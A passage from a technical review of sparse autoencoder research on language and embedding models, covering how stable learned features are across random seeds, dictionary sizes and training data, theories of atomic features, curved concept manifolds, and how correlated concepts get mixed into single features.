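where $d_j^{(k)}$ is direction $j$ in the $k$-th other SAE. In words, it is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a similar direction. The study calls a feature stable if this share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable, and the rest fell in between.

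The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so two of these SAEs share roughly three-quarters of their features. That is well above the 42% for Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, but these SAEs were half the size and were trained on a different model and a different kind of activation, and the test ignored the encoders.

The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable features, and they more often responded to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the unstable features' automated labels and 11.3% of the stable features' labels, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable features' labels and 32.0% of the stable features' labels. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the labels.

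Unstable features also seemed to matter less. The researchers set randomly chosen features to zero and measured how much this worsened the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions from it. Removing stable features did much more damage, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to make up for the unstable features' weaker activity. But these results are averages over all tokens, so they could hide a feature that matters a great deal on the few inputs where it fires.

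The share of unstable features fell early in training but then levelled off at about 8%, where it remained after 10 billion tokens.

#### Different features in the same subspace

If a feature fails to reappear in an SAE trained from a different random initialisation, the new SAE may have lost the information, or it may have divided the same region of activation space differently. To find out which, researchers took all the unstable features of one SAE and found the few directions that best captured their spread. These directions captured the unstable features of other SAEs almost as well, so the unstable features together covered much the same subspace in each run, even though the individual features changed.

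This subspace has an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable features. Two random subspaces that large would also overlap a good deal, so some of the agreement is unavoidable.

A synthetic test shows how the same subspace could yield different features. The researchers generated data from 100 concepts in 32 dimensions. The directions for the first 80 concepts were spread across the whole space, but those for the last 20 all lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. With so many directions in one plane, the spark condition fails, and many combinations of features can produce the same vector. The test shows that this can make features unstable, but the researchers say that it need not account for every unstable feature in a real model.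 A plane is also a much smaller subspace than one spanning 60% of the dimensions.

The subspace finding raises doubt about whether matched features are really related. If every SAE covers the same region densely, a feature in one might lie within 45 degrees of an unrelated feature in another. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Pythia-70M by checking whether matched features fire on the same tokens, and found that the matches were real. The activation strengths of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the median for a feature and its second-best match was at most 0.03.

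Lim and colleagues also found a way to predict a feature's stability from a single training run. Features with many close neighbours in their own SAE were more likely to reappear in other runs. The researchers had expected isolated directions to be the most stable, because a crowded region seemed to leave more freedom to place features differently. A classifier using this and five other easily computed statistics ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% using firing frequency alone. The classifier was trained on Pythia-70M and worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, it needed the statistics rescaled first and was somewhat less accurate. Researchers could use this method to identify which features to distrust without training several SAEs.

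### Why the reported figures differ so much

The average could be 0.80 even if only about a third of features matched. In principle, a third of the pairs could be identical and the rest fall just below the 0.7 threshold.

Song and colleagues' SAEs did agree more than Paulo and Belrose's, even on the same language model. In one pair of SAEs from Song and colleagues, 83% of matched features had a similarity above 0.58. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia-160M pair, the average similarity must be below 0.72, since that was the average for the better-matching group.

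Several differences could explain this:

- **Size.** Song and colleagues used 16,384 features, and Paulo and Belrose 32,768 or more. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs share a smaller fraction of their features.
- **Tuning.** Song and colleagues tried a range of settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement between runs. Their 0.80 is therefore closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what a typical SAE would give.
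- **Activations.** Song and colleagues used the vectors passed between layers. Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs used the output of one component within a layer.

Training length can't be the reason, because longer training improves agreement and Song and colleagues trained on only 500 million tokens.

Stability can fall sharply when more features are active at a time. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-70M, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active and 56% with 128. With 256 active, which is half the number of dimensions, only 3% were stable. Many features in that SAE hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

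An average over all features also hides the difference between common and rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average similarity between runs was 0.96 for the most common features but 0.51 for features that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour would want the figure for rare features.

### Similar dictionaries, different codes

SAEs whose dictionaries agree fairly well may still activate different features on the same input. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time, on Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had an average match of 0.813, but the overlap between the features active on each input (code overlap) was only 0.398.

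Although the second figure looks low, it means that a little over half of each SAE's active features typically agreed. If two SAEs each activate 40 features and have 23 in common, 57 features are active in at least one of them, and the overlap is 23/57, or about 0.40.

There are several likely reasons for the rest:

- Some features have no good counterpart in the other SAE, so they can't fire together with one.
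- A TopK SAE keeps the 40th-strongest feature and discards the 41st, even if they are almost equally strong. A tiny difference in the encoder can swap them.
- Overlapping directions can allow several codes for one vector.

The last of these seems to contribute. Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoders with the slower search algorithm described earlier, which had greatly improved agreement on synthetic data. On Pythia-160M, the same change reduced the overlap from 0.398 to 0.350. If each dictionary allowed only one good code, a better search should have brought the two SAEs closer together.

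This result is compatible with the correlation of 0.90 that Lim and colleagues found between matched features. They looked only at features that passed the stability test, and a correlation depends mostly on large values. The overlap measure includes every feature and counts a barely active one as much as a very active one. The strong activity of stable features can therefore be highly reproducible even if the full list of active features is not.

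### Whether ReLU or TopK is more stable

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which types of SAE share more features across random initialisations. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even with the same number of features active. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found the same. The table gives some of that paper's results for SAEs with 16,384 features, including results for HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$ at once.

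| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
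| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE with 91 active features is clearly more stable than the TopK SAE with 32, although the two have almost the same explained variance. The ReLU SAEs' less accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't fully explain their stability. JumpReLU also has far fewer unstable features than TopK at the same explained variance of 0.902.

Song and colleagues compared seven types of SAE on Pythia-160M and found the reverse, with TopK and BatchTopK features agreeing best across random initialisations. Their ReLU SAEs had many features that fired very rarely and matched poorly, which lowered the average. The number of such features depends on training settings, so this could explain much of the disagreement between the studies.

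Near-copies of features may also contribute. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, found many duplicates in ReLU SAEs. The nearest-neighbour method used for the table above can match every near-copy of a feature to the same feature in another SAE, whereas Song and colleagues' one-to-one method can't. This can't be the whole explanation, because Paulo and Belrose also used one-to-one matching.

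Results on synthetic data are also mixed. In Song and colleagues' small test with 16 concepts, TopK recovered the ground truth far better than ReLU. Choi and colleagues ran a larger test in 768 dimensions, with about 60 concepts active on each input. With 3,072 concepts, both types reached an average match of 0.98. With 9,216, ReLU scored 0.78 and TopK only 0.23. The number of active concepts varied between inputs in this test, which may have disadvantaged TopK because its $k$ is fixed. Current evidence doesn't justify choosing either type on the assumption that it is always more stable.

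### Ways to make the features more stable

Some of the simplest ways to make features more consistent across runs are to train for longer, use fewer features, or let fewer of them fire at once. However, smaller or sparser SAEs represent less of the activation vector, and longer training eventually stops reducing the share of unstable features. Other methods try to constrain training so that different runs find the same solution.

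#### Restricting the directions

Fel, Lubana and colleagues propose one such restriction in *Archetypal SAE* (2025). They require every dictionary direction to lie within the convex hull of the data, so each direction is a weighted average of actual activation vectors. Every run uses the same data, so the dictionaries are all built from the same activation vectors. They tested the method on vision models, where a relaxed version found separate features for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws.

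The risk is that the best directions for reconstruction lie outside the permitted region. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that the researchers could not get archetypal SAEs to reconstruct text activations competitively. They may not have found the right settings, but the evidence for the method so far comes mainly from images.

*Aligned Training* (2026) instead requires the dot product of each feature's encoder weights and decoder direction to be exactly 1. With this constraint, TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features trained on Gemma 2 2B learned more similar features across seeds, from early in training onwards.

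Another approach gives more weight to reconstruction errors in directions where activations vary little. Ordinary training mainly rewards an SAE for capturing directions where they vary a lot, so it does little to make the SAE represent the others consistently across initialisations. The reweighting reduced the number of unstable features in GPT-2 SAEs but substantially lowered explained variance.

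#### Putting the features in order

Matryoshka SAEs sort their features into nested groups and train the smaller groups to reconstruct the input on their own. This encourages the SAE to put broad, important features first. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, take this further by treating every feature as a possible cut-off. The loss is

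$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\ \Big\lVert x - \sum_{i\le \ell} z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

where $p(\ell)$ is the weight given to reconstructing the input from the first $\ell$ features only. Swapping two features now changes the loss, so their order is no longer arbitrary.

Training can favour the wrong strengths when concepts overlap, so a theorem that Wang and colleagues state can't be right in general. According to the theorem, under the spark condition and with non-negative strengths, the best solution is exactly the ground truth, in order of how often the concepts occur. Suppose $d_1$ and $d_2$ have a dot product of 0.5 and the input is $d_1+d_2$, so both strengths should be 1. If the loss gives equal weight to using the first feature alone and using both, the correct strengths have a total error of 1. Raising the first strength to 1.25 lowers the total to 0.875, because it reduces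 the error with the first feature alone by more than it increases the error with both.

Ordered SAEs still did well on synthetic data with 100 concepts in 80 dimensions, where their average match to the ground truth was 0.81, against 0.48 for an ordinary SAE. On Gemma-2 2B, with 4,096 features, the earliest features were more stable than in Matryoshka SAEs, but the advantage over the randomly grouped version disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and 2,048 features. Over the whole dictionary, the ordered SAEs agreed less and reconstructed slightly worse. They could be a reasonable choice for someone who only needs the most important features.

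#### Allowing negative strengths and separating directions

Nelson and colleagues' AbsTopK SAEs, which allow negative feature strengths, also agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did on real activations. On Pythia-160M, the dictionary match was 0.873 for AbsTopK and 0.813 for TopK. The overlap in active features was 0.631 for AbsTopK, or about 31 shared features out of 40, and 0.398 for TopK.

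The drawbacks were a rise in reconstruction error from 0.166 to 0.177 and a lower score on a benchmark that tests whether zeroing features can remove a misleading correlation from a classifier. A feature that can be negative may also be harder to label, since it might need a separate description for each sign.

Nelson and colleagues then added their penalty on overlapping directions, which should leave fewer alternative codes. The search algorithm's overlap rose from 0.398 to 0.472. But the overlap for the SAEs' own encoders was lower than without the penalty (0.526), and the dictionary match fell slightly, to 0.858. On DINOv2, a vision model, the penalty raised the encoders' overlap from 0.524 to 0.585. So far, the negative strengths have helped more clearly than the penalty.

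#### Replacing the encoder

Choi and colleagues suspect that inaccurate codes are a major cause of instability, because the SAE uses them to update its dictionary throughout training. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the learned encoder with an optimisation problem, solved for each input, that finds a good sparse code under the current dictionary. It then uses that code to update the dictionary. ConSDL also re-fits the feature strengths to undo the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty, and pushes apart very similar features that fire together.

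ConSDL was compared with six types of SAE on two language and two vision models, at three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. On average, it had a dictionary match of 0.84 between seeds, and the strengths of matched features (their codes) had a correlation of 0.78. Compared with the best competitor on each measure, ConSDL improved the dictionary match by 1.9% and the correlation by 13.3%.

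Dictionary matching can favour a worse dictionary, one with many duplicate features. In one test on Pythia-160M, ConSDL scored 0.84 without the step that pushes features apart, but about a quarter of its 12,288 features were duplicates. With that step, it had no duplicates but scored slightly lower, at 0.81.

Solving an optimisation problem for every input increases the compute needed for training. Choi and colleagues tested only relatively small models, so it's unclear whether the method would be practical, or as effective, on models with billions of parameters.

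#### Pooling features from several runs

Another option is to combine the results of several runs without making each run more stable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* collects the features from several SAEs, removes near-copies, and keeps the 16,384 that reappear most often. These form the starting dictionary for a new SAE, which is then briefly trained further on about 2 million tokens.

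The new SAE had far fewer unstable features and almost the same explained variance as a standard one. Its average label score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, though it did slightly worse on two benchmarks that measure the effects of removing features. A modest number of source SAEs was enough, but training them still multiplies the compute required.

The brief extra training also made some of the chosen features less stable again. This suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction, and that an SAE will drift back towards them with further training.

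Another drawback of keeping only the most reproducible features is that they tend to be the common ones. Song and colleagues warn that focusing on consistency could lead researchers to overlook rare but important features, such as those for minority groups or low-resource languages. Researchers could also miss features for a rare dangerous behaviour.

### When every run makes the same mistake

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a practical filter for deciding which features to trust. Synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues give this some support. Across the tests, the dictionary match between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with the match to the ground truth, and for codes the correlation was 0.99.

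But a reproducible feature can still be wrong. In Wang and colleagues' synthetic test, ordinary SAEs matched each other better (0.57) than they matched the ground truth (0.48). If the runs had made independent errors, they should have matched each other less well than they matched the truth, as the ordered SAEs did (0.66 with each other, 0.81 with the truth). The ordinary SAEs therefore seem to have made some of the same errors every time. In a real model, the L1 penalty could cause such shared errors with any seed, because it favours features that mix some concepts that occur together.

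Matched features from different runs can also share a wrong label. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate how similar the labels of matched features were. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, while the worst-matched pairs averaged 1.7. But the same automated process labelled the features in both runs, so a confound in the passages it uses can cause the same error in both labels.

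## How dictionary size, training data and curved concepts change the features

The number of features in an SAE and the text it is trained on change the dictionary even more visibly than the random seed does. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that a small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three base64 features: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The researchers called this feature splitting, because one broad feature becomes several narrow ones as the dictionary grows.

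Splitting makes it hard to say which SAE size gives the model's own features if the broad feature disappears in larger SAEs or the narrow ones keep dividing. It would be harmless if larger SAEs kept the broad feature and added detail.

### Moving features between SAEs of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any SAE finds a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts. Their main evidence comes from eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, on layer 8 of GPT-2.

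Their first method, stitching, adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the researchers replace the smaller SAE's similar features with the new one. Trying every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. On GPT-2, they classed a feature as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

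By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE were new. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smallest SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this feature fires, the smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the error of the SAE that has the feature was 0.29 higher. Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, which nobody in this debate disputes.

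The other features overlapped with those in the smaller SAE. Some were narrower versions of a single feature, as expected from feature splitting, but others resembled several features at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, an SAE could learn six features and use two for each input, such as "blue" and "square". It could also learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one for each input. If the dictionary is large enough, a sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, even though the six simpler features describe the same data.

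To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, which had 49,152 features. The second SAE had 2,304 features and reconstructed each direction from about four of them. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini was then given the labels of a feature's parts and asked to pick the original feature from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The second SAE's features also resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features.

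This is decent evidence that many features in large SAEs share components, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations of those components. The four wrong options were random, so a rough match in subject would often be enough to find the right one. The second SAE also captured only 55% of the variation in the directions, and some of the rest could be specific to Einstein. A model might have a separate ground-truth feature for Einstein whose direction happens to lie close to those for scientists and Germany, and the second SAE would still break that direction into parts.

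### A theory in which size and sparsity can vary

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose, by contrast, that a model has one set of ground-truth features, which they call atoms, and that SAEs of different sizes recover different parts of it.

Earlier uniqueness theorems compared dictionaries with the same number of features and the same limit on how many can be active. The new theorem lets both numbers vary. Suppose the true dictionary has $M$ features, of which at most $K$ are active on any input. Suppose also that every combination of $K$ features occurs, with strengths that vary freely, and that sparse codes keep at least a fixed share of their length when decoded. Then, for any rival dictionary that meets the same decoding condition and describes the data exactly:

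- It must use at least $K$ active features on some input.
- If it has fewer than $M$ features, it must use at least $2K$ on some input.
- If it has exactly $M$ features and a limit of $K$, it is the true dictionary in a different order.

The theorem leaves open what happens with more than $M$ features and a limit of $K$ or higher.

In the coloured shapes example, the dictionary of nine combinations needs one active feature where the simpler dictionary needs two, which seems to contradict the first result. One feature is enough only because every blue square contains blue and square in the same proportions. If the strengths of blue and square varied independently, a single "blue square" direction could match only one ratio between them. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether strengths vary independently in real models, and they may not for properties that are simply present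 or absent.

The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers SAEs that are too small to hold every atom. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $p_{(j)}$ be the same figure for the $j$-th most common atom. An SAE with $m$ features recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. In words, an atom must be common enough compared with all the atoms that don't fit. As the SAE grows, the sum shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms, without losing the common ones.

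The guarantee is weak in practice. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guaranteed number of atoms grows only with the square root of the SAE's size $m$, so quadrupling the size doubles the number. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of atoms than the theorem guarantees. The theorem also requires the SAE to have the right sparsity limit $K$ and come close to the lowest possible error. For every pair of atoms, the training data must include enough examples of each one without the other. Lean has verified the theoretical results, so the uncertainty is whether real activations meet the assumptions.

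A broad concept and the narrow concepts within it break the last of these conditions, because a text about cats is always also about pets. A third theorem covers this case and guarantees that a large enough SAE has one feature that fires for the broad concept and one for each narrow concept. It can't guarantee the features' exact directions, because the SAE could subtract some of the "pet" direction from the "cat" feature and compensate by activating "pet" more strongly.

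Peng and colleagues use pets to explain how a broad feature could disappear and come back:

| Features available | What the SAE learns | Feature that fires for all pets |
|---|---|---|
| One | a mixture of pet, cat and dog | yes |
| Two | pet + cat, pet + dog | no |
| Three | pet, cat, dog | yes |

With three features, the SAE needs two active at once ("pet" and "cat"), so a tight sparsity limit can keep it at the two-feature solution no matter how large the SAE is. If "pet" and "cat" always had the same strengths, the two-feature solution would be perfect and a third feature would not improve it.

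### What survives a change of size or training data

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. For each model, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts. They allowed 32 active features in the smallest SAEs and raised the limit in steps to 128 in the largest.

Of the features in the SAEs with 4,096, 72.6% had a match in all five larger SAEs on Gemini Embedding 2, and 69.4% did on Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. A match again meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The researchers also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with another seed, which helps separate the effect of size from that of random initialisation:

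| Features in the SAE | Matched in an SAE of the same size with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 32,768 features, moving to a larger SAE lost only slightly more features than changing the seed did. Most of the disagreement at that size may therefore not come from splitting. The row for this size is an easier test than the others, though, because only two of the SAEs were larger.

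But the threshold of 0.7 is too loose to rule out splitting. If "pet" and "cat" are at right angles and equally strong, the direction "pet + cat" has a similarity of 0.707 to "pet". The two would count as a match, although one fires for all pets and the other only for cats. Comparing when features fire is a better test. When a match required a correlation of at least 0.7, 59.7% of the 4,096 features persisted on Gemini and 66.4% on Nemotron. Both figures are higher than one would expect from the usual account of splitting.

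Persistent features also tended to be more common, as the theory predicts. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 features, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time.

#### Different training text

To test the effect of training data, researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five different mixtures of text, including one made up entirely of datasets built from Wikipedia and one with no such datasets. Between 26% and 59% of features matched, depending on the pair of mixtures compared. For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, and 1% matched for a typical pair of mixtures.

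SAE features therefore depend on the training text far less than PCA directions do, but at least two-fifths of them still changed. Some pairs of mixtures shared datasets, so agreement between mixtures with no shared datasets could be towards the lower end of the range. A new seed alone would have changed some of the features, though. Features that were common in both mixtures were much more likely to match, so someone looking for a rare behaviour would benefit from training on text that contains it.

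#### Broad features that come back

For the last prediction, the researchers needed concepts with known broad and narrow levels. They used the first letters of words, cities grouped by country and continent, and species grouped by genus, family and so on. For each label, they chose the single feature that best identified it on one half of the data and tested it on the other half. Average accuracy was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 features for every level, including the broadest. (For continents, they had to put the question "what continent is [city] in" into the text. With city names alone, no SAE had a reliable continent feature.)

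Words beginning with "a" show the predicted dip. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the best "a" feature fired.

| Features in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate features had taken over most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". At the largest size, those narrow features existed alongside a general "a" feature.

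The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed 128 active features at every dictionary size. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features, and only indirectly from dictionary size.

Leask and colleagues' largest GPT-2 SAE has 128 times as many features as their smallest, but the average number active rose only from 35 to 44. Their large SAEs may have learned combinations because the sparsity penalty was too strong. Repeating the test with a second SAE on dictionaries that allow more active features would show whether the Einstein feature still breaks into the same parts.

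The atomic theory assumes that every SAE uses the true sparsity limit $K$, but $K$ is unknown, and the researchers used different limits at different sizes. When they retrained the SAEs with 32,768 features to allow 128 active features, like the two larger SAEs, persistence fell from 48.5% to 39.3% on Gemini and rose from 38.9% to 41.5% on Nemotron. The broad result holds, but the exact figures depend on a limit that the theory provides no way to choose.

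Breaking features into parts also cannot settle which ones are basic. Leask and colleagues wrote the features of a large SAE as sums of features like those in a small one. Peng and colleagues did the reverse with a "transform" feature from an SAE with 4,096 features. They rebuilt its direction almost exactly from 17 features of their largest SAE, including ones for the word itself, the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers. Both kinds of sum are possible because all the directions lie in the same space.

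The tests also used only embedding models. Language models produce an activation vector for each token at each layer, and these vectors may behave differently. Peng and colleagues suggest studying them next.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

Some concepts seem to form curves or surfaces, although both sides have so far treated a concept as a direction along which a model can move by a greater or lesser amount. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed only in the day of the week and the time, and found that the activation vectors formed a circle. The vectors for years formed a helix, and those for colours formed a bowl-like surface. A smooth curve or surface like these is called a manifold. Moving an activation vector along one of these manifolds changed the model's predictions smoothly,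 so the shapes seem to affect what the model does.

A circle makes it easy to see why the features might not be unique. Suppose it is centred on the origin and the SAE can use only positive strengths. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point on the circle, with at most two active at a time. They can still do so if all three turn by 10 degrees, or by any other angle. If the data are spread evenly around the circle, every such set has the same average sparsity and the same L1 penalty, so the training loss gives no reason to choose one over another. (Days of the week may cluster at seven points, which would favour some positions. Hue varies more continuously.)

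Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features is active everywhere on the manifold, and their strengths give the position.
- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own stretch, with little overlap.
- **Dilution:** many features overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

On synthetic data with 48 known shapes, four of them present in each input, SAEs captured the shapes best when they allowed about four active features, and did worse with fewer or more. On Llama, five types of SAE all needed far more features to reconstruct a manifold than it had dimensions, so the researchers class them as diluted. In the case of calendar years, some features fired on years with the same last digit, while others tracked the decade.

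The decoder directions of the different SAEs matched only weakly, and so did their codes on random text. But on inputs from a single manifold, the codes gave very similar maps of it. The SAEs had divided the same shape into different pieces, much as SAEs with different seeds covered similar subspaces with different unstable features. These SAEs differed in type and settings, though, so we can't infer from this comparison how much of the disagreement between seeds comes from manifolds.

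Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary features can produce a curve if they tend to fire together in a pattern. They took 12 month-related features from their largest Gemini SAE, recorded their strengths on all 366 dates, and recovered the curved arrangement of the dates from those strengths alone. This shows that a fixed set of features can represent a curve, but not that another SAE would learn the same 12. They also picked these features by inspection, and months have natural boundaries that hues lack.

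### The shape each type of SAE assumes

Different types of SAE can also divide the same activations differently because of how their encoders work. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these differences from the region of activation space in which a feature can fire.

In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a feature fires when a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries passes a threshold, so it fires for every activation on one side of a flat boundary. For each concept to have its own feature, a flat boundary must separate that concept from all the others. No flat boundary can do this for a concept that occupies only the middle part of a direction, with different concepts at weaker and stronger values.

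In a TopK SAE, a feature's region also depends on the competing features. Hindupur and colleagues show that these regions are made up of pyramids, which suit concepts that differ in angle. But TopK uses the same number of features for every input, which works poorly if some concepts need more dimensions than others. For instance, truth may need only one dimension, while the days of the week need two. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can vary the number of features from input to input.

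Bhalla and colleagues found signs of these assumptions on Llama. They coloured the space around the days of the week by which feature was strongest, and the boundaries differed between TopK and L1 SAEs in a way consistent with the theory. Two well-trained SAEs of the same size could therefore have different features simply because their types differ.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE, SpaDE, to handle both curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions. In their experiments, it found concepts that the other types missed. But on Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found that SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance, while the standard types mostly reached about 85%. More flexible assumptions may make reconstruction considerably worse.

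### Training the SAE to preserve the model's output

One early attempt to limit splitting changed the SAE's training objective, because activation vectors can carry distinctions that the model never uses. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) put the SAE's output back into GPT-2, ran the remaining layers, and trained the SAE to keep the next-token probabilities the same. They trained a second version to also keep the activations in later layers close to the originals.

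| What the SAE has to match | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in GPT-2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation vector | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

For about the same damage to GPT-2's predictions, the new SAEs needed at most about half as many active features. Their features were also less similar to their nearest neighbours, by an average of 0.17 for the output-only version and 0.04 for the other, which suggests less splitting. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

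However, the output-only SAE produced very different activations in later layers, so GPT-2 may have reached the same predictions by another route. Braun and colleagues also report that the SAE's features were not robust across random seeds, so requiring features to matter for the output can reduce their number without making the set unique.

### What could settle the dispute

To rule out the view that features depend on the SAE's size, supporters of the atomic theory would need results from language models' token-level activations, with a rule for choosing the sparsity limit in advance. As the SAEs grew, features from different runs should increasingly fire on the same inputs, and features already found should stop changing. A text about Einstein should activate both a general "scientist" feature and an "Einstein" feature whose direction no longer contains "scientist".

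Their opponents would need to show that large SAEs still learn combinations when the sparsity limit allows many active features and the strengths of the parts vary independently. If larger SAEs kept learning new combinations and the broad features never returned, the recovery principle would not describe real models.

The most direct test for curved concepts would be to train one type of SAE many times with different seeds and record where its features fall on a manifold such as hue. If they fall in the same places each time, the colours have natural divisions, which supports the atomic account. If their positions vary freely along the curve between runs while reconstruction stays equally good, a larger dictionary will not make those features unique.

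## How correlated and nested concepts get mixed in one feature

An SAE can learn the wrong features even when training works as intended, because the wrong features sometimes give a lower loss. Suppose a model has one direction for "dog" and another, at right angles to it, for "labrador". Every text about labradors is also about dogs, so "dog" is the parent concept and "labrador" is its child. If the SAE has only one feature for the pair, the loss is lowest when that feature mixes the two directions, even though "dog" is the more common concept.

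### The best single feature is a mixture

Let $e_1$ be the parent's direction and $e_2$ the child's, both of length one. The activation vector is $e_1$ with probability $p$ and $e_1+e_2$ with probability $q$. The SAE's only feature points at an angle $t$ from the parent:

$$d = \cos t\; e_1 + \sin t\; e_2$$

To keep the calculation simple, the SAE has no offsets and uses the same direction to encode and decode (a "tied" SAE). It therefore reconstructs $x$ as $(d\cdot x)\,d$, with an error of $\lVert x\rVert^2 - (d\cdot x)^2$. That is $\sin^2 t$ when the parent occurs alone and $2-(\cos t+\sin t)^2 = 1-\sin 2t$ when both occur, so the expected error is

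$$p\,\sin^2 t + q\,(1-\sin 2t)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\tan 2t = \frac{2q}{p}$$

The best angle is zero only if the child never occurs.

| Share of the parent's inputs that include the child | Best angle | Cosine with parent | Cosine with child | Error compared with a pure parent feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% ($q=p/4$) | 13.3° | 0.97 | 0.23 | 24% lower |
| 50% ($q=p$) | 31.7° | 0.85 | 0.53 | 62% lower |

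In the 50% case, the feature's strength is 0.85 on texts about other dogs and 1.38 on texts about labradors. Someone who reads only its strongest examples would see only labradors and might label it "labrador", although it fires on every dog. More training text of the same kind would not help, because the mixture is the best solution for that text.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained one-feature SAEs on data like this, with the child present in 20% of the parent's inputs. The feature was about a quarter as similar to the child as to the parent, close to the calculated ratio of 0.24, even though their SAEs also had offsets and a ReLU.

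### Hedging: too few features for correlated concepts

Hedging happens when an SAE has too few features to represent every concept and lowers its error by reconstructing several concepts badly instead of one well. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help in the nested case, because the child concept never occurs without its parent, so mixing the child into the parent's feature doesn't make that feature fire on any extra inputs.

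The concepts need not be nested. In further tests, the second concept could also occur without the first:

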